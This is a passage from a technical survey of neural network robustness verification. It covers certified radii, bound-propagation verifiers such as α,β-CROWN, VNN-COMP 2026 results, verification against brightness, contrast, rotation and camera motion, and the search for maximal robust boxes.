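| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was only 0.057 points, but their certified share differed by up to 83 points between the best and worst seeds. On the Mars images, the standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

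Part of this variation comes from measuring at a fixed ε. The mean certified share drops by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.001 in the radii, about a quarter of a grey level. Images whose proofs time out also count as uncertified, so some of the variation may reflect how hard a network is to verify rather than how stable it is. Bracketing the stable radius of each image would separate the two but take much more computation.

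Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest gains in those papers were between 2 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that many of the gains are unconvincing. The comparison is suggestive, but their own networks had ordinary training, while the papers concern methods designed to make networks certifiable, which may vary less between seeds. The experiment does show that a user who retrains a network can't assume the new one has similar certified radii, even if its accuracy is the same.

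On MNIST, choosing the best seed on one set of images would work for new images too. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves, the correlation between a network's results on the halves was at least 96.6%. On the Mars images it fell as low as 31.1% at one radius, but chance could account for much of the disagreement, because the seeds differed by only about 6 points at that radius and each half had only 50 images.

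### Reusing a finished proof

Successive queries about one image differ only in ε, but most verifiers start each one from scratch. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether a MILP solver can reuse work from earlier queries, a technique called warm-starting.

The example network shows why this can help. Suppose the solver has proved that radius 0.25 is safe by splitting on both units. When both units are active, score B minus score A is 2·x1 − 1, and x1 is at most ε, so the difference is at most 2ε − 1. The same limit holds when only one unit is active, and when neither is, the difference is −1. These limits hold for every ε, so the solver can check radius 0.375 by substituting it into 2ε − 1. The result is −0.25, which proves the ball safe without a new search. At 0.5 the limit reaches zero, and the old proof can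 no longer show whether the ball is safe.

In general, each case in the solver's search tree gives a bound that changes linearly with the limits on the inputs. A new query can reuse the old tree and these bounds. If the ball has grown, some cases the solver had discarded may need further splits.

Bosman, Liu and colleagues tested this with SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver, on three MNIST networks and ten images. They first tried 20 radii from 0.001 to 0.4 in steps of 0.02, then refined the boundary from both sides in steps of 0.002 until a query exceeded the one-hour limit. Without warm-starting, 474 queries timed out and 321 gave an answer.

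Starting from a proof at one radius to check a larger radius that was also safe cut the mean time from 538 to 16 seconds on one network, from 730 to 83 on another and from 503 to 21 on the third. Starting from a SAT answer slowed other SAT queries from 142 to 731 seconds on average. In a binary search, an UNSAT answer is followed by a larger radius, and reuse worked well when that radius was also safe. A SAT answer is followed by a smaller radius, which may be safe, but the experiment did not test starting from a SAT answer to check a safe radius.

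Bosman, Liu and colleagues report that warm-starting also settled 300 of the 474 queries that had timed out, though the categories in their results add up to 255. The reported speedups seem to cover only the queries that were settled, so they overstate the speedup a user should expect on any given query that timed out.

They also reused work between different images, which cut the mean time by 85%, and between different networks, which cut it by 64%.

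Bosman, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SYMPHONY is far from the fastest solver for these problems. It also has no attack to find counterexamples quickly. The gains may not carry over to the best verifiers, which, like MIPVerify, compute new limits on the hidden units for each ball. These limits appear as coefficients in the constraints, so changing ε alters much more of the problem than the allowed range of the inputs, and some of the old bounds may no longer be valid.

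## Scaling up with bound propagation and branching

Bosman and colleagues measured their radii with BaB and α,β-CROWN. Both verifiers bound every unit in a network and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose. A MILP solver does the same, but it typically solves a linear program for every case. α,β-CROWN mostly replaces the linear program with matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run for many cases at once. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved robustness properties of a network with 138 million parameters.

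### From intervals to linear functions

The simplest way to bound a network is to pass intervals through it, layer by layer. A weighted sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. A ReLU then raises any negative limit to zero. On the example network, this method reproduces the earlier crude hand proof, which certifies every ε below 1/4.

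The bound is loose because intervals don't record which input produces each limit, and in a deep network this can loosen the bound further at every layer.

Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, present an algorithm called Fast-Lin that encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

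u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Units that are always active or always inactive are already linear. Fast-Lin works backwards from the output to the input. To find an upper bound on a score, it replaces each undecided unit with its upper line if the unit raises the score and with its lower line if the unit reduces it. The result is a linear function of the input that is never below the score. Its maximum over an ℓ∞ ball is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so no solver is needed.

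On the example network, z1 and z2 both lie between −2ε and 2ε, so the lines have slope 1/2. The upper lines are (z1 + 2ε)/2 and (z2 + 2ε)/2, which gives

score B ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The input x2 cancels because it raises one unit and lowers the other, so score B stays below 1 for every ε below 1/3. The relaxed linear program in the MILP method gives the same bound, 0.9 at ε = 0.3.

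In a deeper network, Fast-Lin needs limits for the units in every hidden layer. It computes them by applying the same procedure to each layer in turn, so loose limits in an early layer make all the later ones looser.

On small networks, Weng and colleagues' algorithms certified a radius within a factor of two to three of the exact one from Reluplex and ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, their bounds were usually within about 10% of those from methods based on linear programming, and the algorithms ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. The algorithms handled networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on a single CPU core.

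### A limit on fast approximation

Weng and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a certified ℓ1 radius within a factor of two or three of the true one unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Such a guarantee would make exact solvers much less necessary. More precisely, under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of true to certified radius of (1 − o(1)) · ln n for networks with n units, where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.2.

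The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a list that together contain every item. Computer scientists already knew that set cover is hard to approximate within this factor. Weng and colleagues translate set cover problems into ReLU networks, so a good approximation of the radius would give a good approximation of the smallest cover.

This result rules out a guarantee for all networks, but trained networks may be easier than ones constructed to encode set cover. The result also concerns the ℓ1 norm, while most radii measured so far use ℓ∞. For any particular network, a user can still close the gap with more computation, usually by branching.

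### Branching on undecided units

If the bounds don't settle a query, the verifier splits an undecided unit into its active and inactive cases, as Reluplex does, and computes new, usually tighter bounds for each. The table shows the search on the example network, where the verifier needs to prove that score B stays below 1.

| Case | Upper bound on score B | At ε = 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
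| No split | 3ε | 1.2 | split on h1 |
| h1 inactive | 2ε | 0.8 | proved |
| h1 active | 3ε | 1.2 | split on h2 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2ε | 0.8 | proved |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2ε | 0.8 | proved |

Every final case has the bound 2ε, so the same splits prove stability for every ε below 1/2, the full stable radius. Making h1 active doesn't help by itself, because the relaxed h2 can still be as large as ε at the corner (ε, ε), where its true value is 0.

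Branching makes the method complete, as it does for Reluplex. With bound propagation, each case takes much less computation, but the number of cases can still double with every split.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

The α and β in α,β-CROWN are two sets of adjustable numbers. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Fast-Lin gives the upper and lower lines the same slope, but any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so the verifier can choose whichever slope gives the best final bound.

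A network with one input x shows how the choice of slope affects the proof. Its score for class A is 0.1 + 2·ReLU(x), and its score for class B is x. The margin of A is 0.1 − x + 2·ReLU(x), which equals 0.1 + |x|, so the network always predicts A. Around the input 0.5 with ε = 1, x ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Fast-Lin bounds the ReLU from below by a line through the origin with slope 1.5/2 = 0.75, which gives a lower bound of 0.1 + 0.5x on the margin. This bound falls to −0.15 at x = −0.5, so the proof fails. With a slope of 0.5, the lower bound is 0.1 for every x in the range, and the proof succeeds without a split.

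α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, the method used to train networks but applied here to raise a bound. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. It also optimises the slopes used for the limits on hidden units. On the two-input example network, this makes no difference, because the upper bound on score B uses only the upper lines, which have no free slope.

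The β values let the verifier use the condition that defines each case of a split. Suppose it splits the one-input network into x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. When x ≤ 0, the ReLU is 0 and the margin is 0.1 − x. Minimising this over the whole ball gives −1.4 at x = 1.5, which is outside this case. To account for the condition, the verifier adds β·x to the margin, with β ≥ 0. Since x is never positive in this case, the sum is never above the true margin, so its minimum over the ball is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the sum is 0.1 for every x, which proves the case.

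In this example, the verifier could have cut the interval at 0 instead. A condition on a unit deep inside a network usually doesn't translate into an interval for each input, but a β value can still represent it. Once every unit is fixed, the best β values give the exact minimum margin for the case. If no input satisfies a case's conditions, the bound can rise without limit, and the verifier discards the case.

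According to its developers' account in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real input but exclude some solutions of the relaxation. Its BICCOS component infers such inequalities during branch and bound, and GenBaB extends branching from ReLUs to other nonlinear functions. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass its tight bounds to a MILP solver. The version entered in 2025 added Clip-and-Verify, which the developers say can cut problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying certain control systems.

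### How NeuralSAT learns from failed cases

NeuralSAT uses bounds of this kind inside an SMT-style search with clause learning. The search sets each ReLU to active or inactive, and a second component bounds the network's output to check whether a counterexample is still possible.

On the example network at ε = 0.4, the search could run like this:

1. NeuralSAT makes h1 inactive. Score B is at most 0.8, so there is no counterexample, and it records that h1 must be active.
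2. With h1 active, the bound is 1.2, which settles nothing. NeuralSAT makes h2 inactive, and the bound falls to 0.8. It records that h2 must be active if h1 is.
3. Both units must now be active, and score B is again at most 0.8. No choices remain, so the answer is UNSAT.

With two units, these are the same cases as in the branching table, so the recorded constraints save no work here, but they do in larger networks, as in Isac and colleagues' PICID.

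NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no parameter tuning, unlike many other verifiers.

### The verification competition

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers on a shared set of problems every year since 2020. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits in a benchmark usually add up to no more than six hours.

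The scoring rules in 2025 and 2026 were the same:

- A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points.
- An incorrect answer loses 150 points.
- A timeout, an error or an "unknown" earns nothing.
- Faster answers earn no extra points.

The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100. They usually don't know the right answers in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a working counterexample.

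In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. PyRAT, a French verifier, came third behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Kaulen and colleagues list networks ranging from synthetic ones with about 100 parameters to VGG16 with 138 million.

In July 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that the organisers can use as a baseline.

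| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | Instances solved | Of these, proofs | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |

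α,β-CROWN left 209 of the 3,373 instances unsolved, or about 6%. It also solved all 245 instances in a separate track for less widely supported benchmarks.

Doug Wehbe and competition co-organiser Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, a new verifier, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines several existing techniques with a GPU solver for branch and bound, and none of its answers in the main track was judged incorrect.

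NeuralSAT fell two places, although Ladner and colleagues list the same version of its code as in 2025. It gave 86 incorrect answers on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, and 8 on a benchmark designed to expose bugs, so it scored zero on both. If those 94 answers had been "unknown", it would have finished third, with about 1,866 points. The count includes missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many answers were false proofs.

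### Where branching matters

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with an attack, then tries the linear bounds with and without optimised slopes. It never branches, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much branching adds.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 54 | 139 | 0 |
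| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 0 |
| Malware images | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 120 | 121 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 0 | 127 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 0 | 139 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 0 | 123 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

On the malware images, bounds alone were almost enough. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN proved more than twice as many properties as SuperSimple. Three tools solved each of the 186 instances within 116 seconds, including those based on properties that Reluplex couldn't settle in 2017.

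SuperSimple ran on CPUs and α,β-CROWN on a GPU, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of branching. The zeros for the photographs and the vision transformers arise partly because the developers of α,β-CROWN built those benchmarks without the images that simple linear bounds could already verify.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 instance, whereas the earlier DLV could only search that network for adversarial examples. Some of these instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they contain more kinds of nonlinear function, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved.

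Proofs also remain slow for networks trained to be certifiable. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs and were tested at ε = 2/255. The solver certified the smaller one on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%, so that network classifies between 66.0% and 72.6% of them correctly and stably. For the wider network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%, so it could be the more stable one despite its lower certified share.

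Kaulen turned 60 of these queries into a benchmark for 2026. Eighteen had timed out and another 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 queries, more than any other tool.

### What a fixed ε leaves out

Every robustness instance in the competition has a fixed ε. A tool earns 10 points for determining whether the network is stable within that ε, so the score doesn't measure how large a radius the tool could certify. If two verifiers both prove an image stable at 1/255, they receive the same points even if one could also prove 2/255 and the other would time out. Comparing their certified radii would require running both tools in a search over ε.

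One benchmark comes close to such a search by testing nine traffic-sign images at ε = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness for any of the other nine. The results therefore give upper bounds on the stable radii but no lower bounds.

The choice of instances also affects the totals. Removing easy images makes a benchmark better at separating tools, but the share solved no longer shows how stable the network is on typical images. Each benchmark carries 100 points, so one instance from the 12-instance benchmark on safety certificates for control systems counts as much as 90 safeNLP instances.

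A false proof can also go unnoticed, because the rules penalise it only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 instances and received 100 points, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and received 61.5. The benchmark's creators had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, and Ladner and colleagues note that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

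A ranking also does not show how much the tools' relative performance varies from one instance to the next. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* finds that the best verifiers complement one another and that none is consistently ahead. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN had competitive results on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other could not. A user who wants the largest certified radius for one image may do better by running several tools than by relying on the top-ranked one.

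### Confidence in place of a proof

Some tools accept a weaker guarantee in return for more answers. SobolBox, which competed in 2025 and 2026, evaluates the network at many sampled inputs and improves the most promising ones. If it finds no violation, it may answer UNSAT, which its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". On the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark, none of its 115 UNSAT answers was incorrect. On a benchmark of image generators, two of its 21 answers were incorrect.

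PT-LiRPA (2025) estimates the range of each hidden unit from sampled inputs, then uses these ranges to set the linear bounds on each ReLU. It reports larger radii than methods that prove the ranges, but its radii hold with 99% confidence rather than being proven.

In the example network, the larger radius comes from sampled limits that are too narrow. The true limits on z1 and z2 are ±2ε. If the samples only reach ±1.6ε, the bound on score B falls from 3ε to 2.6ε, and the certified radius rises from 0.33 to 0.38. The true radius is 0.5, so the certified ball happens to be safe. But at ε = 0.55, where the true limits are ±1.1, the same calculation would certify an unsafe ball if the sampled limits were narrower than ±0.45.

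Random samples can fall far short of the worst case when there are many inputs. If a unit adds up 784 pixels and each can change by up to ε, its value changes by 784ε at one corner of the ball. When the pixel changes are random and independent, the sum almost always changes by less than about 50ε. An attack that follows the unit's gradient moves directly toward that corner.

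## An aircraft-taxiing classifier tested for noise, brightness and contrast

The radii and boxes so far limit how far each input value can move. For a camera, it is often more useful to know how much brighter a scene can get, or how far the camera can tilt, before the prediction changes. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) measures stability to noise, brightness and contrast in a prototype Airbus classifier that recognises objects near a taxiing aircraft. According to the paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects verification to become one way of showing that a neural network meets its rules, but considers current tools limited in scale and in the properties they can express.

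Airbus collected video from 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. Elboher and colleagues took greyscale crops from the taxiing footage, each centred on one object, and reduced them to 32 × 32 pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and the study verified only those 1,145.

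### Brightness and contrast as inputs

For noise, Elboher and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball. The other two changes each depend on a single number. If x′ is the original image, pixel i becomes:

- brightness: x′_i + b, with b between −β and β
- contrast: μ + c·(x′_i − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ

The constant μ is a mean pixel value, 0.2585 in the experiments. A contrast factor above 1 moves each pixel further from μ, and a factor below 1 moves it closer.

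For a fixed image, the brightness formula is linear in b and the contrast formula is linear in c, so an extra layer in front of the network can compute either one. For brightness, the layer takes the original pixels and b as inputs and adds b to every pixel. For contrast, the layer takes only c as input and uses a weight of x′_i − μ for pixel i. The verifier then receives an ordinary network with an interval for each input. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, but any verifier that handles ℓ∞ balls would work.

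A brightness query therefore has one free input instead of 1,024. The stable set is a range of values of b, each corresponding to a whole image. If the pixels may also vary by up to ε, the stable set becomes a region in the plane with axes β and ε.

On the example network at (0, 0), a brightness change of b moves the input to (b, b). Score B is then 2b when b is positive and 0 otherwise, so the prediction is stable for every b below 1/2, including all negative values. With brightness changes up to β and noise up to ε, score B can reach 2β + 2ε, so a pair (β, ε) is safe when β + ε is below 1/2, and the safe pairs form a triangle.

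Contrast and noise don't combine this way, because the layer would have to multiply c by a pixel that also varies, and verifiers typically support only linear operations here. Each image also needs its own contrast layer, because the pixel values are built into the weights.

### Following the edge of the safe pairs

Elboher and colleagues tested five noise levels and six brightness levels, or 30 pairs per image. They used monotonicity to reduce the number of queries. A counterexample for one pair is still a counterexample if either level is raised, and a proof for one pair still holds if either level is lowered.

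Their algorithm starts with the most noise and the least brightness. After a SAT answer it lowers the noise by one level, and after an UNSAT answer it raises the brightness by one level. The table shows this on the example network, with the queries numbered in order. The algorithm deduces the unnumbered answers.

| Noise ε | β = 0.05 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.35 | β = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
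| 0.4 | 1: UNSAT | 2: SAT | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.3 | UNSAT | 3: UNSAT | 4: SAT | SAT | SAT |
| 0.2 | UNSAT | UNSAT | 5: UNSAT | 6: SAT | SAT |
| 0.1 | UNSAT | UNSAT | UNSAT | 7: UNSAT | 8: SAT |

Eight queries settle all 20 pairs. In general, the number of queries grows with the number of rows plus the number of columns, not with their product. This guarantee no longer holds if a query times out, because nothing can be deduced from a timeout. The algorithm then marks the pair as unknown and searches the remaining noise levels at that brightness.

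On the runway classifier, Marabou ran 13,231 queries for noise and brightness, and the algorithm deduced the other 59% of the answers. For contrast, which has a single parameter, a binary search like the one over ε avoided 62% of the queries. Both percentages are relative to querying every value. The algorithm's advantage is smaller when compared with a separate binary search at each noise level, which would need at most 15 queries per image if none timed out. The algorithm used about 12.

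### The largest changes Marabou proved harmless

The table gives the number of images with each result. The noise and brightness rows cover 1,097 images, because the analysis of the other 48 exceeded the limit of 80 hours per image.

| Change | Proved stable | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
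| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Noise, ε = 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 8 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |

For 87% of the images, the prediction stays the same under every brightness change up to 0.5, which is half the range from black to white. This was the largest value tested, so the true limits may be higher. For 21% of the images, the prediction stays the same under every contrast change up to 90%.

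The network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness changes. Some difference was expected, because the noise ball of radius 0.1 contains every image that a brightness change of up to 0.1 can produce. At that radius, 829 images have a counterexample for noise, against 24 for brightness. The comparison is less clear at ε = 0.05, where almost half of the images are undecided. Proofs also took longer for noise, averaging 1,887 seconds at ε = 0.1, compared with 70 to 84 seconds for brightness alone.

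Elboher and colleagues find the result reassuring, because engineers can partly reduce camera noise but can't control the weather or the time of day. However, random sensor noise rarely comes close to the worst case in an ℓ∞ ball, so the counts don't measure how often real noise would cause an error.

The brightness formula adds b without capping the result, so a pixel at 0.8 becomes 1.3 when b is 0.5. A camera would record 1, the maximum. The proof covers the image with the 1.3 pixel, but not necessarily the one the camera would produce.

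### Why rotation is harder

An earlier tool, Semantify-NN, includes the cap. It was introduced by Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. It also places extra layers in front of the network, but its layers can contain nonlinear functions. The cap needs only two ReLUs, because ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) equals v when v is between 0 and 1, 0 when v is below 0, and 1 when v is above 1.

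Rotation needs more complicated functions. To compute a pixel's value after a rotation by θ, the layer finds where that pixel was in the original image and averages the original pixels around that point, giving closer ones more weight. As θ changes, the point moves along a circle. Near the corner of a 28 × 28 digit image, it passes from one pixel to the next about every 3 degrees, so the value can change between black and white several times during a modest rotation. Bounding such a curve with one straight line above it and one below leaves a large gap between the lines.

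Whole-pixel shifts are easier to check, because there are finitely many shifted images and the network can classify each one. Mohapatra and colleagues did this in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds.

Linear bounds have another limitation. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier using them certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies the set's convex hull, which contains every mixture of those images. Suppose a change with one parameter moves the example network's input along a half circle of radius 1.2, from (0, 1.2) through (1.2, 0) to (0, −1.2). Score B is at least 1.2 along the whole path, so the prediction is always B. But (0, 0), halfway between the two ends, belongs to class A, so no single pass can certify the path. If the verifier splits the path at (1.2, 0), score B is at least 1.2 throughout the convex hull of each quarter circle, so two passes can succeed.

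For rotation, Mohapatra and colleagues estimate that plain splitting would need about 40,000 parts. They therefore divide each part into smaller pieces, compute limits on every hidden unit for each piece, and merge these into one interval per unit. All the pieces then share one set of linear bounds, which saves most of the computation.

On a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 units, the average certified angle was 0.6 degrees without any splitting. Splitting the angle range into half-degree parts with 100 pieces each raised it to 46.2 degrees. A grid search found class changes at 51.4 degrees on average, which left about 5 degrees undecided. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average certified angle was 14.8 degrees and class changes appeared at 37.5, which left about 23 degrees undecided. These averages are for 200 images, each tested against one randomly chosen rival class, so another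 class might take over at a smaller angle.

### Choosing the size of each part

Splitting the range works well here because there are only one or two parameters, whereas an image has hundreds of pixels.

The size of the parts still matters. A verifier wastes time on parts that are too large to prove, and very small parts make little progress. Before their work on VHAGaR, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, built VeeP, which chooses the size of each part from the results of the previous ones. It starts at the original image and works outwards. For each new part, VeeP fits two curves to recent results:

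- one predicts the certified lower bound on the margin for a part of a given size;
- the other predicts how much of the range the verifier certifies per second.

VeeP picks the part size with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted margin. In one brightness example, it began with parts of 0.0001 and 0.001 and then chose 0.0028. If a proof fails, it tries a smaller part, and it stops when a part of 0.00001 fails.

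VeeP assumes, but doesn't prove, that a counterexample lies just beyond the end of the certified range. On average, it certified at least 96% of the distance to the nearest known counterexample in 29 minutes. Repeated halving certified 74% in 54 minutes, and equal parts certified 73% in 62 minutes. The tests covered brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, but not rotation.

### Moving the camera

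Rotating an image in its own plane is the same as rolling the camera, but turning the camera sideways or moving it forward changes the perspective. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against such movements. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway.

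Take a camera that turns sideways by an angle ψ. The pixel in column u now shows what used to be in column

u0 = x_c + f·tan(φ + ψ),

where x_c is the centre column, f is the focal length in pixels, and φ is the angle at which the camera sees column u. The row shifts as well. The tangent grows without limit as its angle approaches 90 degrees, so the function isn't Lipschitz continuous everywhere. In the experiments, the nearest such point was at least 72 degrees away, far outside the ranges tested.

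For each pixel, Durand and colleagues evaluate the brightness at sample angles and fit a few straight lines above and below the curve of brightness against angle. The lines may cross the curve between samples, but a Lipschitz constant limits how far, and moving the lines outwards by that amount makes them valid bounds. VENUS, a MILP-based verifier, then checks the network within these bounds.

Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Only 16% of the test images could be certified as stable when the camera moved by up to 10 cm, and 1% when it rotated by up to 1 degree. They take this as a sign that the classifier is vulnerable to camera motion. However, the bounds also include images that no camera movement could produce, so an image that fails certification may still be stable.

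The method assumes that nothing blocks the view and, unless the camera only rotates, that the surface is flat. A turned camera also captures areas beyond the edge of the original image, so the method has to fill in those pixels. On CIFAR-10, for sideways turns of up to 2.5 degrees, it certified 34% of the images when it filled in black and 42% when it repeated the edge of the image.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) tightens similar bounds for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and computes them on a GPU. Cohen and Ducoffe also worked on the taxiing study.

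### Brightness or angle compared with an ℓ∞ radius

A bound on brightness or angle is in units that an engineer can compare with operating conditions, and it can extend much further than an ℓ∞ radius. At the input (0, −0.6), the example network has a stable radius of 0.2, because raising x1 and lowering x2 by that amount brings score B to 1. A brightness change b moves both inputs in the same direction, so the prediction is stable for every b below 0.5. But the brightness bound does not cover changes that move x1 and x2 in opposite directions.

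An ℓ∞ radius protects against such combinations, including ones that nobody has modelled. For the 235 runway images certified at ε = 0.05, it guarantees stability to any brightness change up to 0.05 and any contrast change up to about 6.7%, since a contrast change of γ moves even a white pixel by only 0.74·γ.

The same radius gives almost no information about robustness to rotation. Rotating a digit by a few degrees can change a pixel at its edge from black to white, a difference of 1. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include that change would contain every possible image, including those of other digits.

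## Giving each feature its own bound: the largest robust box

An ℓ∞ ball gives every feature the same tolerance, so the network's most sensitive direction sets the tolerance for all of them. A box gives each feature its own lower and upper limit. Most verifiers accept boxes as readily as balls, but finding a good box is much harder. A ball has only one size to search for, whereas a box around a 784-pixel image has 1,568 limits.

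In the example network, x1 limits the ball around (0, 0) to radius 1/2, but x2 can move by any amount less than 1 in either direction if x1 stays at 0.

### Maximal boxes and maximum boxes

A stable box is maximal if moving any of its sides outwards would let in an input with a different prediction. It is maximum if no other stable box is larger by a chosen measure, such as volume. A single input can have infinitely many maximal boxes.

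Suppose both inputs to the example network lie between −1 and 1. A box in which x1 runs from −1 to a and x2 runs from −b to b is stable when a is below 1/2 and a + b is below 1. For a given a, the best b is just under 1 − a, which makes the area just under 2(1 + a)(1 − a).

| Right-hand limit a | Limit b approaches | Area approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
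| 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every box in the table is maximal, up to an arbitrarily thin strip at the boundary. The area is greatest at a = 0, where it is twice the area of the best ball. But the input (0, 0) is then on the right-hand edge of the box, so the box contains no ball around the input, and the certificate doesn't cover any increase in x1.

The best box depends on how its size is measured. The sum of the side lengths, like the area, is greatest at a = 0, but the product of the distances from the input to the four sides is greatest at a = 1/3, which leaves some room in every direction. A user could also set a minimum tolerance for each feature. If a must be at least 0.3, for example, the area can still reach 1.82.

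### Maximising volume with relaxed bounds

Liu and colleagues maximise the product of the tolerances, and they give each feature the same tolerance in both directions so that the input doesn't lie on an edge of the box. On the example network, the largest such box is no bigger than the ball at (0, 0), but it is bigger at (0.25, 0). There the ball has radius 0.25 and area 0.25, while a box with tolerances of 0.25 for x1 and 0.5 for x2 has area 0.5.

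Checking a candidate box exactly would take too long, so Liu and colleagues bound the scores with parallel lines, as Fast-Lin does. They also compute interval bounds, which handle each ReLU exactly, and keep the tighter bound for each unit. A box counts as safe if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score by at least a small constant.

These bounds change smoothly enough with the tolerances to have gradients, which show how to adjust all the tolerances at once. The search uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns each safety condition into a penalty in the objective:

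1. Gradient descent adjusts the tolerances to increase the volume while keeping the penalties low.
2. The method increases the weight on any condition that the box still violates, and gradient descent runs again.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, if the box still fails a condition, the algorithm shrinks every tolerance by 1% at a time until the box passes.

The last step ensures that the result is a certified region, even if the optimisation went badly, but the relaxed bounds limit its size. On the example network at (0.25, 0), they certify a ball of radius about 0.208, with area 0.17, and a box with tolerances of 0.14 and 0.39, with area 0.22. That box is close to the largest they can prove. The largest symmetric box that is actually robust has more than twice its area.

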